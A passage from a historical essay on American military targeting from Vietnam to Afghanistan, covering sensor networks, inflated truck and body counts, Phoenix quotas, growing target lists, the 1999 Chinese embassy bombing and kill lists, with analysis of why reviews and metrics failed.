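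Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors over the life of the system. Their batteries lasted only weeks. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official air force history, 700 to a little over 800 sensors were in place at once during two of the busiest seasons. The most common type was a metal spike about 31 inches long that detected vibrations in the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Other sensors carried microphones and hung in trees by camouflaged parachutes. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive.

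The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. At the centre, two IBM 360-65 computers matched each signal with the sensor's position on an electronic map of the Trail. Analysts watched the results on screens and worked out where a convoy was going and how fast.

The centre predicted a convoy's position from its average speed. Suppose a convoy passes one group of sensors and reaches another, 2 kilometres down the road, eight minutes later. Its average speed is 15 kilometres an hour, so it should reach a point 5 kilometres further on in 20 minutes. The centre can send that point's coordinates to an aircraft, whose crew can bomb at the predicted time without seeing a truck. But if the convoy slows to 10 kilometres an hour, it will still be about 1.7 kilometres short when the bombs fall. Crews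 usually dropped weapons that covered a wide area, because the sensors could not locate each truck exactly.

In 1971 General William McBride watched the Igloo White centre at work and judged that its information was less than five minutes old. People still interpreted the signals and flew the aircraft, so Igloo White was closer to a decision-support system than to an autonomous weapon. Gunships used their own night sensors to find most of the trucks they attacked. In an operation called Commando Bolt, the air force tried bombing the positions where it predicted trucks would be. General Alton Slay, who ran operations for Seventh Air Force, the American air command in Saigon, later doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

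### How the North Vietnamese evaded the sensors

Wind, thunder and frogs often registered on the sensors as traffic. According to an air force report, *Igloo White* (1971), when an engine detector went off, microphones beside it confirmed trucks 50 per cent of the time. The North Vietnamese caused more false alarms by driving animals along the Trail, playing recordings of truck engines near the sensors, and hanging buckets of urine in trees to set off those that detected human scent. They also searched for and destroyed the sensors.

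A greater weakness was that the Americans could plant sensors only on roads they knew about. By Nalty's account, the Trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, many of them under cover, and engineers kept building bypasses. Drivers also learned the air force's timetable and ran convoys in the gap between the American day and night crews. The day crews flew home in the late afternoon, partly to suit the mechanics' shifts.

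Each dry season, aircraft bombed much the same choke points until, one officer said, they looked like the surface of the moon with a road across it. Because the targets changed so little, the North Vietnamese knew where to put their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns.

### Counting trucks

Seventh Air Force claimed its aircraft had destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry-season campaigns. Daytime flights failed to find the expected wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had taken them.

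The essay *Kill Chain* (2026) credits the CIA with observing that the trucks claimed in a single year outnumbered all those in North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces that remark to Senate staff citing an embassy estimate. But the agency's own figures support a similar criticism. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) estimated the country's fleet at 18,000 to 23,000 trucks. The air force had reported nearly 18,000 destroyed and 7,000 damaged in 1971 alone.

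Intelligence agencies already discounted the pilots' reports, counting 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. This gave nearly 48,000 losses from 1965 to 1971. North Vietnam had kept 10,000 to 12,000 trucks in the early years of the war and had since imported about 36,400. By those figures it should have had almost no trucks left, but the CIA believed that the fleet had roughly doubled. Either the loss estimate was still too high, or the agency had missed many imports.

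The air force's claims were also hard to reconcile with its own estimates. The unit that ran the surveillance centre thought about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any time. In the dry season of 1970–71, Seventh Air Force initially claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926, about six times as many, in less than seven months. The total was possible, because North Vietnam sent replacements and crews may have hit some trucks more than once. But when gunship crews videotaped their attacks, analysts could confirm no more than half the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy a truck.

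Some officers trusted the figures. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews counted a kill only if the truck exploded or burned. The air force historian Eduard Mark later found that truck imports roughly matched claimed losses, and concluded that the claims were at least a reasonable starting point. The match is weak evidence, because Hanoi may have ordered trucks for its 1972 offensive as well as to replace losses.

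The CIA, Senate staff and some air force officers challenged the numbers, and the air force tightened its criteria and removed about 1,500 trucks from one season's total. *Kill Chain* therefore goes too far in saying that the system's own output was the only measure of its performance and that nobody outside had the standing to challenge it. But the main feedback came from the people and machines carrying out the strikes. If a crew followed a false signal to an empty road and reported explosions, the mistake could enter the record as a success and justify more strikes. If a convoy used an unknown road, analysts saw less traffic and could credit the bombing. Correcting errors like these requires independent evidence, such as wrecks on the ground or the amount of supplies reaching the South, and someone with the authority to act on it.

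That evidence arrived in the spring of 1972. The sensors, which covered only the known roads, had shown a big drop in truck traffic after January. But at the end of March North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the Trail undetected. An air force analyst told his commander that everyone now recognised the estimates had been wrong.

### How much got through

Estimates of the supplies that survived the bombing differed enormously, even among people with access to the same records. Nalty and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report these figures:

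| Who made the estimate | Campaign or period | Share of supplies that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | 1970–71 dry season | 11.7 per cent |
| General William Momyer, its former commander | 1970–71 dry season | About 25 per cent |
| Joint Chiefs and CIA | Assessment of early 1969 | 65 to 80 per cent |
| Thomas Thayer, Pentagon analyst | The war as a whole | More than two-thirds |
| General George Keegan, air force intelligence | 1968–69 | At least 85 per cent |

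These figures do not all measure the same thing. Seventh Air Force, for example, subtracted supplies that the enemy used up along the way. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs and the CIA agreed on how much the strikes destroyed but disagreed about the consequences. The Chiefs held that Hanoi could not replace the losses. CIA analysts calculated that Hanoi's forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day from outside, so Hanoi could make up for the losses by sending a little extra. If the analysts were right, even an accurate count of destroyed trucks would have been a poor measure of how the war was going.

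Colonel Herman Gilster, who analysed the campaigns statistically for the air force, judged them more favourably. He argued that the supplies getting through Laos fell sharply in the last two dry seasons, and suggested that Hanoi may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks were running down. Momyer had taken the lack of a major attack in spring 1971 as proof of success. Defenders of the bombing could explain both a quiet spring and an invasion as results of its effectiveness, which made their case very hard to test.

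The defenders also argued, reasonably, that strikes in Laos may have helped protect American troops during the withdrawal that began in 1969 by delaying an offensive. Defense Department reviewers could not tell whether shortages had held Hanoi back or whether it was waiting for the Americans to leave, and they recommended that the bombing continue. By then, the electronic barrier had cost $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment and $450 million for guided bombs and aircraft modifications, plus about $200 million a year for operations.

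### The body count

In South Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, the American commander until mid-1968, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. After each fight, units reported the number of enemy killed, and this body count became a leading measure of progress and of an officer's performance. In 2026, commentators compared the body count with American tallies of targets struck in Iran.

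In April 1967 Westmoreland told Johnson that enemy losses now exceeded replacements everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson raised the strategic question of whether the enemy could also add divisions whenever the Americans did, and where it would all end, but he approved more troops that summer. In January 1968 the communists attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

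Pressure to report high body counts made it easy to count civilians as soldiers. Between December 1968 and May 1969 the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 10,900 enemy dead in Operation Speedy Express, in the crowded Mekong Delta, but captured only about 750 weapons. The army said it had captured so few because aircraft and night patrols had killed many of the enemy and some guerrillas did not carry weapons. In 1972 the army's inspector general estimated that the dead included 5,000 to 7,000 civilians.

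Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who responded, 61 per cent thought units had often inflated the body count, while 26 per cent thought it was reasonably accurate. Later evidence partly supports the minority view. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put communist military deaths from 1954 to 1975 at 1.1 million, and the Pentagon had claimed about 950,000 from 1965 to 1974. The totals cover different years and may count different kinds of deaths, but they suggest that enemy losses were enormous. Hanoi accepted those losses and fought on, so even an accurate body count would have misled commanders about their progress.

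Bombing villages in the South may also have strengthened the enemy. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, 2018) examines a computer system that graded each hamlet's security. The computer rounded a detailed score to a whole grade, which planners used to allocate air strikes. Hamlets just either side of a rounding threshold were therefore very similar but received different amounts of bombing. Those bombed more heavily later had weaker local government and more activity by the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents. Using hamlet records from 1969, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas also found in 2011 that bombing shifted control towards the insurgents.

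Leon Gouré of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, had drawn the opposite conclusion from interviews in the 1960s. He thought that air strikes demoralised the Viet Cong and that many villagers blamed the insurgents for attracting the strikes. His interviewees were mostly prisoners, defectors and refugees, who may not have been typical. The hamlet studies offer a better comparison, but they do not measure what bombing did to supply routes in Laos.

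### The Phoenix Program's quotas

The Phoenix Program, which the CIA helped organise with the South Vietnamese government in 1967, targeted the Viet Cong's secret political network, including its tax collectors and village party leaders. Local offices pooled intelligence and kept lists of suspects. Police, militia and special units then tried to capture or kill the suspects, or persuade them to defect. Officials called all three results "neutralisation".

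Planners set a national goal of 1,800 neutralisations a month, or 21,600 a year, and divided it among the provinces. Officials reported 19,534 in 1969 and 22,341 in 1970. A quota could push a reluctant police chief to pursue suspects he had been ignoring. It also gave him a reason to arrest people who were easy to find, or to count a dead villager as a Viet Cong official.

William Colby, who led the American side of the wider pacification effort, told Congress in 1971 that Phoenix had recorded 20,587 people killed, 28,978 captured and 17,717 defectors since the start of 1968. When a congressman asked whether he was certain that officials could tell a Viet Cong member from a loyal citizen, Colby said he was not.

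People killed made up 16 per cent of the Phoenix total in 1968 and 37 per cent in 1970. Officials tightened the rules for counting prisoners, which may explain some of the change. Most of the killings, however, did not start from the lists of suspects. Guenter Lewy reported in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that only about 6 per cent of the roughly 10,400 people counted as killed between January 1970 and March 1971 had been specific targets. Soldiers and militia killed most of the others in ordinary operations. This weakens the charge that Phoenix was mainly an assassination programme, but it also makes the totals a poor measure of how well its intelligence worked.

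Most of the people Phoenix recorded held low posts in villages and hamlets, or none. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) used its records to argue that staying out of the Viet Cong gave villagers little protection. Rex Douglass (2016) analysed files on 73,712 suspects and found that the single total combined several distinct kinds of suspect and ways of targeting them.

Former enemies gave defenders of the Phoenix programme their best evidence. The journalist Stanley Karnow interviewed communist veterans for *Vietnam: A History* (1983). General Tran Do called Phoenix extremely destructive, and Colonel Bui Tin said it had cost the movement thousands of its organisers. Nguyen Thi Dinh, a Viet Cong leader, told Karnow that she had never feared a division of troops as much as a couple of infiltrators. Her account suggests that a few well-placed informers did harm that the monthly quota could not fully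 measure.

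## Air campaigns that needed more targets, 1991 to 2003

During the Vietnam War, American crews often had to bomb a bridge many times to bring it down. By 1991, a single stealth aircraft with a laser-guided bomb had a good chance of destroying a chosen building on one mission. Air forces could hit far more targets, so they needed more targets worth hitting and better information about what each building contained.

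### How the Iraqi target list grew

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Later that month Colonel John Warden, who led an air force planning group in the Pentagon called Checkmate, proposed a six-day bombing campaign against 84 targets. He wanted to cut Saddam Hussein off from his people and his armed forces, and his plan largely left out the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Planners in Saudi Arabia then reworked the plan and added targets for five months. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned in August 1991, traced the growth of the strategic list:

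| Date | Targets on the list |
|---|---|
| Late August 1990 | 84 |
| Mid-September 1990 | 174 |
| Mid-October 1990 | 218 |
| Mid-January 1991 | About 480 |
| Late February 1991 | More than 700 |

The list grew almost sixfold before the bombing began on 17 January and by roughly half during the war. Much of the early growth followed a change in strategy. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush sent reinforcements so that the coalition could drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Commanders wanted to weaken that army first, and planners added the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, to the list, along with bridges and depots that supplied the front.

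Some of the added targets contributed far more than others. According to the survey, attacks on refineries stopped about 90 per cent of Iraq's refining, but the army had stored enough fuel for a six-week war. The list contained two nuclear sites on the eve of the bombing, but United Nations inspectors later found more than 20. Planners had therefore listed hundreds of other targets while missing most of Iraq's nuclear programme. *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991) reported that the bombing had broader purposes and a wider range of targets than wartime briefings had suggested, and that Pentagon officials now admitted more readily how badly it had hurt civilians.

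A long list also affected how crews attacked each target. General Buster Glosson, who ran the planning group in Saudi Arabia, feared that political leaders might stop the war within days, so he spread the first strikes across the whole list. Planners had assumed that eight F-117 stealth aircraft would drop eight bombs on a typical target, but they cut this to one or two. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad*, called this a "veneer" strategy and blamed it for the poor results in the capital.

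Arkin, a military analyst, inspected nearly every bombed site in Baghdad in 1991 and 1993. He found no concrete evidence that any leadership target there was in use when the bombs hit. Ministers had moved out before the war with their files and equipment, and the defence ministry was working from a Ministry of Youth building. Iraqi officials told Arkin that the bombing had hardly affected their decisions. They had an obvious reason to say so, but American intelligence agencies reached similar conclusions. In early February the CIA judged that Baghdad's secure communications with its forces around Kuwait were only "moderately degraded". The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that Baghdad could still order missile launches and choose new targets for them in the last days of the war.

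Warden disagreed. He thought the strikes had reduced Saddam to a command system little better than those used at Waterloo. Arkin replied that Saddam had long relied on couriers and personal meetings, so destroying telephone exchanges hurt him less than it would have hurt an American commander.

Much of the target list had no reliable damage estimate. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997) found enough evidence to judge the results of strikes on fewer than half of the strategic targets in its database. It also found that clouds, smoke, dust and humidity hampered the sensors that crews used to identify targets. Planners could therefore add targets faster than analysts could assess the results of earlier strikes.

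### The Al Firdos bunker

At the end of January 1991 the planners began targeting bridges in central Baghdad, because they suspected the bridges carried fibre-optic cables used to send missile launch orders. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the attacks were not worth the danger to civilians. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, told Glosson to hold off. The planners then turned to other communications targets. On 13 February F-117 crews flew 37 strikes over the city, the most of any day in the war.

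One of the targets was the Al Firdos bunker in the Amiriyah district, which American intelligence had identified as an active command post. Civilians were sheltering there overnight. The bombing killed at least 200 of them, and more than 400 by Iraqi counts. The bombs hit the intended building, but the planners did not know who was inside. American officials continued to say that the bunker had a military use.

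Afterwards Powell asked his staff what value there was in "making the rubble bounce", and officials in Washington insisted on approving every target in Baghdad. Arkin thinks Powell misunderstood the campaign. Only 287 tons of bombs and missiles hit Baghdad, while American aircraft dropped 84,200 tons in the whole war. But Powell's question was a good one, since Arkin also found that the bombing of Baghdad had little identifiable military effect.

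The new approval rule, like President Johnson's Tuesday lunches, gave senior officials control over individual targets without requiring them to review the strategy. On the last day of the war, crews dropped 21 bombs on the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party, the heaviest attack on a leadership target in Baghdad.

### General Clark's 2,000 targets

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, stop expelling ethnic Albanians from the province of Kosovo and withdraw his forces. Allied leaders had no firm plans beyond the first few days or weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work*. The master file held 169 targets just before the campaign. In the first week crews flew an average of only 48 strike sorties a day, according to the same magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*.

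Any NATO government could reject a target, and the allies at first ruled out central Belgrade. A nomination could take two weeks to pass through American and NATO channels, according to *Wesley Clark's War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. When Milošević did not give in, the allies widened the range of targets and eventually flew more than 600 sorties a day. By June the master file held more than 970 targets.

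General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, demanded 2,000 targets. He had some reason to want a long list, because allies might veto many of the nominations and approval was slow. But the number was nearly 12 times the opening list, and it did not specify what striking the targets was supposed to achieve. Jon Lindsay, who served in the campaign as a US Navy intelligence officer, described the result in his book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). As *Kill Chain* retells his account, the goal made it easy to justify almost any target by some connection to Milošević's government.

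Senior commanders also disagreed about which targets mattered. Clark wanted to attack the Serbian army in Kosovo. General Michael Short, who commanded NATO's air forces, wanted to put pressure on Milošević and the ruling elite. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short complained that people outside the military had chosen targets unlikely to make Milošević negotiate. The number of targets could rise without settling this dispute, because a tank shelter and a party office each counted as one target.

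### How NATO came to bomb the Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had nominated the target, the only one it put forward during the war. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress that July, describes a series of checks that all failed to catch one wrong location.

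In March, intelligence officers had begun considering as a target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. They knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber crew needs coordinates. In mid-April an officer looked for the building on two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of the maps marked the headquarters or showed the embassy at its current site.

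The officer then estimated the headquarters' position with techniques that soldiers use to locate distant points on a map. According to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*, this meant comparing the numbering on a parallel street. If number 2 stands at a known corner on one street, number 2 on the next street might be roughly level with it. The method can suggest a neighbourhood, but street numbers are too irregular to identify a building for bombing. The officer picked out the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the real headquarters according to Tenet and 440 metres according to Lindsay.

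Staff searched for protected buildings near the proposed target and found none. Several American databases might have exposed the mistake, but they all listed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and some CIA employees knew where it was. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite pictures showed no flags or other signs of an embassy.

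Tenet said that analysts built the databases to record targets and gave little attention to places that crews should avoid. Updating old records was unrewarding work, and managers often cut it first when resources were short. Commanders could use a new target folder that week, but an updated embassy address helped only if someone later nominated the building.

Officials reviewed the nomination at three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. Staff at the American military's European Command and the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database. They matched because a mapping analyst had entered the same estimate in the database, so the comparison could not reveal an error in it.

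One intelligence officer outside this process heard about the nomination by chance and doubted it, because he remembered that the headquarters was a block from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He did not know that the building was already on the strike list, and he left for training before he could pass the information on.

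When the analyst returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the attack was set for that night. He called Naples again, where another officer told him the aircraft was on its way. Officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. In Lindsay's account, someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, and he could not name a concern. He had good reason to think it was the wrong building, but he did not know it was an embassy.

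China's government did not accept that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the Observer and Politiken quoted unnamed NATO officers who said that the alliance had attacked the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American officials denied this. If the newspapers were right, the bombing would be poor evidence of faulty target checks. Tenet described his own agency's failures in detail, which lends his account some credibility, but he also had a reason to reject the more damaging explanation that the attack was deliberate.

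### Why more checks did not help

Lindsay calls the problem circular reporting. Each office adds a document that seems to confirm a claim, but all the documents depend on the same original source. Readers see a thick folder and assume several people have verified the claim.

Additional reviewers catch more errors only if they rely on separate evidence. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss the same error only once in 1,000 cases. If the second and third reviewers repeat the first reviewer's search in the same database, one error in ten still gets through. Extra signatures can also let more errors through, because later readers may take them as proof and check less carefully.

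Lindsay also studied special operations targeting in Iraq, where he saw how a target folder could become hard to question. Analysts nominated a target, summarised it on a slide that left out much of the reasoning, and gathered more intelligence about it. The case looked stronger as the folder grew. Staff had many ways to add information but few ways to check the original assumption. They also became reluctant to ask whether a suspect might be harmless, or even a potential ally, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt.

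The embassy folder fits this description closely. It did not warn that the target had been located by a rough method, so reviewers assumed that the coordinates were sound. But NATO used similar folders to hit hundreds of other targets without comparable errors. A standard format is useful, but it becomes dangerous when reviewers cannot see which facts are uncertain, as the old record of the school in Minab would show again in 2026.

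After the bombing, Tenet announced that American agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved and would ask other governments to help locate their buildings in future wars. These measures gave the targeting staff outside information that they could not have found by reviewing the same folder again.

### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

American commanders concluded from the 1991 and 1999 wars that they needed to strike moving targets faster. In 1991 they had devoted more than 4,700 sorties to Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but postwar intelligence found no proof that they had destroyed one, according to Marzolf's *Time-Critical Targeting* (2004). The launchers moved before the aircraft arrived. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people worked on targeting, a number the army later used as a benchmark for its AI software. A special team in the air operations centre in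 Saudi Arabia handled urgent targets, including Iraqi leaders.

Marc Garlasco, who led the Pentagon's work on high-value targets, recommended 50 strikes on leaders, none of which killed its intended target. Early damage reports could also be misleading. In April 2003 British officials announced that an air strike in Basra had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, but American forces captured him alive that August.

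Garlasco left the Pentagon two weeks after the invasion and joined Human Rights Watch, which investigated four of the strikes. Its report *Off Target* (2003) found that these four had killed dozens of civilians. In Baghdad's Mansur district, a B-1 bomber dropped four bombs on a house where intelligence had placed Saddam, killing an estimated 18 civilians. Garlasco has unusual knowledge because he worked for both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, but for the same reason his account and the organisation's findings are not fully independent. The Pentagon did, however, acknowledge there had been 50 high-value targets.

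Analysts often located leaders by their satellite telephone signals, which could place a caller only within a radius of about 100 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. A circle of that size covers about 2.6 hectares, which in a city may include dozens of homes, so a bomb that landed within a few metres of its coordinates could still hit the wrong house.

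*Kill Chain* blames the speed of the process, and says it moved too fast for anyone to discover that it was hitting the wrong buildings. The evidence points at least as much to poor intelligence. An extra hour might have revealed that a family was at home, but it would not have made the telephone signal more precise, and the leader might have left by then. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made the more practical recommendation that commanders get better intelligence or not carry out such strikes at all (RFE/RL, 2003).

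*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) described the team's safeguards during the war, including an estimate of collateral damage before each strike. Human Rights Watch also credited the coalition with trying to avoid unnecessary casualties overall. But an estimate of harm around a building does not test whether the intended person is inside. After a run of failed strikes, someone should have asked whether satellite telephone signals were good enough evidence for bombing a house.

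### What John Fyfe saw in the operations centre

Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force studied urgent strikes in the 2003 war and compared shifts led by American officers with those led by British officers. The British worked under tighter rules of engagement and took more time to weigh the risks. Fyfe said they had a "very positive dampening effect" on the hurried and sometimes chaotic pace. Several times, a British officer stopped the operation from moving ahead too quickly. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

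Fyfe had been a senior duty officer in the centre, and he also drew on interviews and draft military reports, according to the book's description at Barnes & Noble. His observations show that experienced officers could slow an urgent operation and still approve strikes, but they do not prove that slowness caused the clean record. The British-led shifts may have had fewer strikes or easier targets, and their tighter rules may have removed the riskiest cases before anyone considered them.

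Luck could also explain part of the result. If one urgent strike in 100 went badly wrong no matter who was in charge, a shift team that oversaw 100 strikes would still have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an incident. A fair comparison would need the number and type of strikes on each shift, and the number of targets that escaped while officers deliberated. Fyfe's description of officers stepping in is stronger evidence, because it shows how a pause could prevent a mistake.

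The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) said that its commanders in the region had authority to attack urgent targets as soon as intelligence arrived. This authority had clear limits, so commanders could act quickly without feeling obliged to strike at every opportunity. British officials also influenced some American plans for particular targets.

### When a delay is worth having

Safeguards take time. A report quoted by UK Defence Journal compares them to friction, which cannot make a moving object go faster. Whether the lost time is worthwhile depends on what people can learn from it and what they might lose. In simple terms, a delay is worth having when

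*e* × *H* > *m* × *V*

where *e* is the chance that the delay will expose a mistake, *H* is the harm a mistaken strike would do, *m* is the chance that the target will escape, and *V* is the value of hitting it.

In the embassy case, the headquarters could not move, so *m* was close to zero for a delay of a day or two. The officer with doubts had already found information to support them, so *e* was high. NATO would have lost almost nothing by postponing the strike. Delay is more harmful when the target is a Scud crew preparing to fire, because both *m* and *V* are high. Iraqi leaders were also likely to move, but attacking them at once was less valuable because the intelligence was poor and the bombs would probably miss.

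In the roughly three weeks between the mistaken calculation and the bombing of the embassy, staff passed the same coordinates from office to office. The officer who nearly caught the error remembered the street independently of those coordinates. A delay helps only if someone has different information and a clear way to stop the strike.

### How much the target lists explain the victories

All three campaigns achieved their immediate aims. Iraq left Kuwait in 1991, Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in 1999, and Saddam's government fell in 2003. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power research group, calls the 1991 campaign arguably the most successful in history. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the Kosovo war, called the 1999 campaign a conclusive success, in a remark that opens Lamb's *Operation Allied Force*. Criticism of the growing target lists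 and the few terrible errors has to account for these results.

In 1991 more than half of all coalition strikes hit Iraqi ground forces. Weeks of bombing destroyed equipment and encouraged desertion before the ground offensive, which lasted about four days. Adding the army and its supply lines to Warden's original list therefore served the aim of the war. The case for bombing leadership targets in Baghdad is much weaker, since Saddam stayed in power for another 12 years.

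Kosovo is harder to judge because NATO won without a ground invasion. Belgrade accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, after allied crews had flown about 7,000 strike sorties. By then Russia had stopped backing Milošević's refusal, NATO was discussing a ground attack, and Kosovo Albanian fighters were on the offensive. Short called the targeting "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation concluded in 2001 that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused. He also found that NATO had largely failed to destroy Yugoslav forces in the field. If Hosmer was right, a long target list helped NATO partly because the targets it had not yet bombed made the threat of further attacks believable. This supports preparing many targets, but it does not justify a goal of 2,000 or require NATO to strike everything on the list.

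In 2003 ground troops reached Baghdad in three weeks with strong air support. Supporters of faster targeting also noted that Iraq launched no Scuds, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* links to better preparation. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq still had any Scuds. The 50 leadership strikes had little measurable effect. Saddam's government collapsed while he was still alive, and American soldiers did not capture him until December.

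## Lists of people to kill or capture, 2001 to 2016

The attempts to bomb Saddam Hussein were part of a much wider hunt for individuals. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet gave President George W. Bush a plan for operations against terrorists in 80 countries, according to *No Silver Bullets*, a roundtable on the removal of terrorist leaders. American forces began to list al-Qaeda's members because the group had no power stations or ball-bearing plants to bomb.

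People are difficult targets because they move, swap phones and share names with strangers, and when one dies another can take over his job. The pool of lawful targets was also very large under the American interpretation of the law. The government claimed the right to attack any member of an enemy armed group, whatever his role, as the law professor Gregory McNeal explained in Lawfare's *How to Make A Kill-List*. Many foreign lawyers would allow attacks only on members with a continuing part in the fighting. The length of an American list therefore depended mostly on how many names the intelligence agencies could find and which people they thought worth pursuing.

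### How one raid leads to the next

The Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the most secretive American military units, hunted insurgents in Iraq with a cycle called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate". For example, its analysts might find a man who made roadside bombs in Baghdad through an informant or a phone number, then fix him by establishing which house he was in that night. A team would finish the job by capturing or killing him, then exploit the house by collecting papers, copying phones and questioning anyone it had detained. Analysts would compare the numbers in his phone with those they already held and disseminate the results to other teams, which might raid his supplier before dawn.

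This cycle is designed to end with new target nominations, rather than the damage report that ends ordinary targeting, because insurgents hide and each one can lead to others. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded JSOC from 2003 to 2008, put analysts from several agencies alongside the raiding teams to speed up the work. By his account, the teams carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 a month two years later.

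Such a list grows when each raid adds more names than it removes. Suppose each raid removes one name and produces *k* new ones, of which a fraction *v* pass vetting. The list then changes by *kv* − 1 names per raid. If each raid yields four new names and half of them pass, the list grows by one name per raid, or 300 names after 300 raids. As a network breaks up, each raid should produce fewer new names, so *k* should fall and the list should shrink. But *v* may rise if staff start accepting less important people, and then the list can keep growing after the network has weakened. Analysts can't tell from the list's length alone whether the network has weakened, so it helps to know the rank of the people on it.

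### The Afghan list

In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force kept a Joint Prioritized Effects List of people to kill, capture or watch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and America's Kill Lists*, American generals told Senate staff in 2009 that the list held 367 "kill or capture" targets and that each listing required two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence. The total was 669 in the summer of 2010 and 744 that September, according to leaked documents described in Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2015).

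Some of this growth followed a change of strategy, as President Barack Obama sent 33,000 more troops and McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in June 2009, pursued the Taliban more aggressively. The allies had also widened the criteria in October 2008, when NATO defence ministers made drug networks legitimate targets because the Taliban earned money from the drug trade. About 50 of the 367 people on the 2009 list were traffickers. When NATO's supreme commander ordered wider attacks on drug producers, the German general Egon Ramms called the order illegal. NATO then required officials to investigate each drug target individually.

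Adding a name took about a month. Staff gathered intercepted calls, informants' reports and photographs, and a regional commander decided whether to add the name. Each person received a priority from one to four. In the eastern province of Kunar, only one of the 44 people listed in September 2010 had the highest priority, and more than 80 per cent had priority three, according to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. A former officer of SEAL Team 6, a navy commando unit, complained that by 2010 his colleagues were chasing "street thugs".

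A stricter standard could keep the list short. German officers, who ran the northern region, sent each file to a headquarters near Berlin and then to their defence ministry. They accepted only suspects who had ordered, prepared or joined attacks, and they often asked allies to remove names. Northern Afghanistan accounted for 11 of the 744 names, though it saw less fighting than the south and east.

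The leaked entries suggest high turnover. A Taliban commander the allies code-named "Doody" was number 3,673, but the list never held many more than 750 people at once. If officials numbered entries consecutively, they had opened more than 3,600 files by early 2011.

Doody was a mid-level commander with a priority of three. In *Untargeted killing*, the geographer Derek Gregory used a leaked military summary to reconstruct a British helicopter attack on him in February 2011. Staff confirmed Doody's identity at 10.03 that morning. Fourteen minutes later, the helicopter crew, who had lost sight of him, fired a missile that missed him, killed a boy and badly wounded the boy's father. The crew then wounded Doody with cannon fire. Identifying Doody correctly did not protect the people nearby.

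In other cases the identification itself was wrong. Clark's *The Takhar attack* investigates an American strike in September 2010 that killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. American officers insisted that they had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor whom they had tracked by phone. The researcher Michael Semple later found Amin alive in Pakistan. Analysts had apparently merged two men into one file. That file had the same weakness as the one on the Belgrade embassy, because further surveillance of Amanullah's phone would only have confirmed that the phone belonged to the man they were following.

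### How officials approved a name

McNeal's *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014) remains one of the most detailed public accounts of how American officials built lists of people to kill or capture. He drew on government documents, military training material, press reports and interviews.

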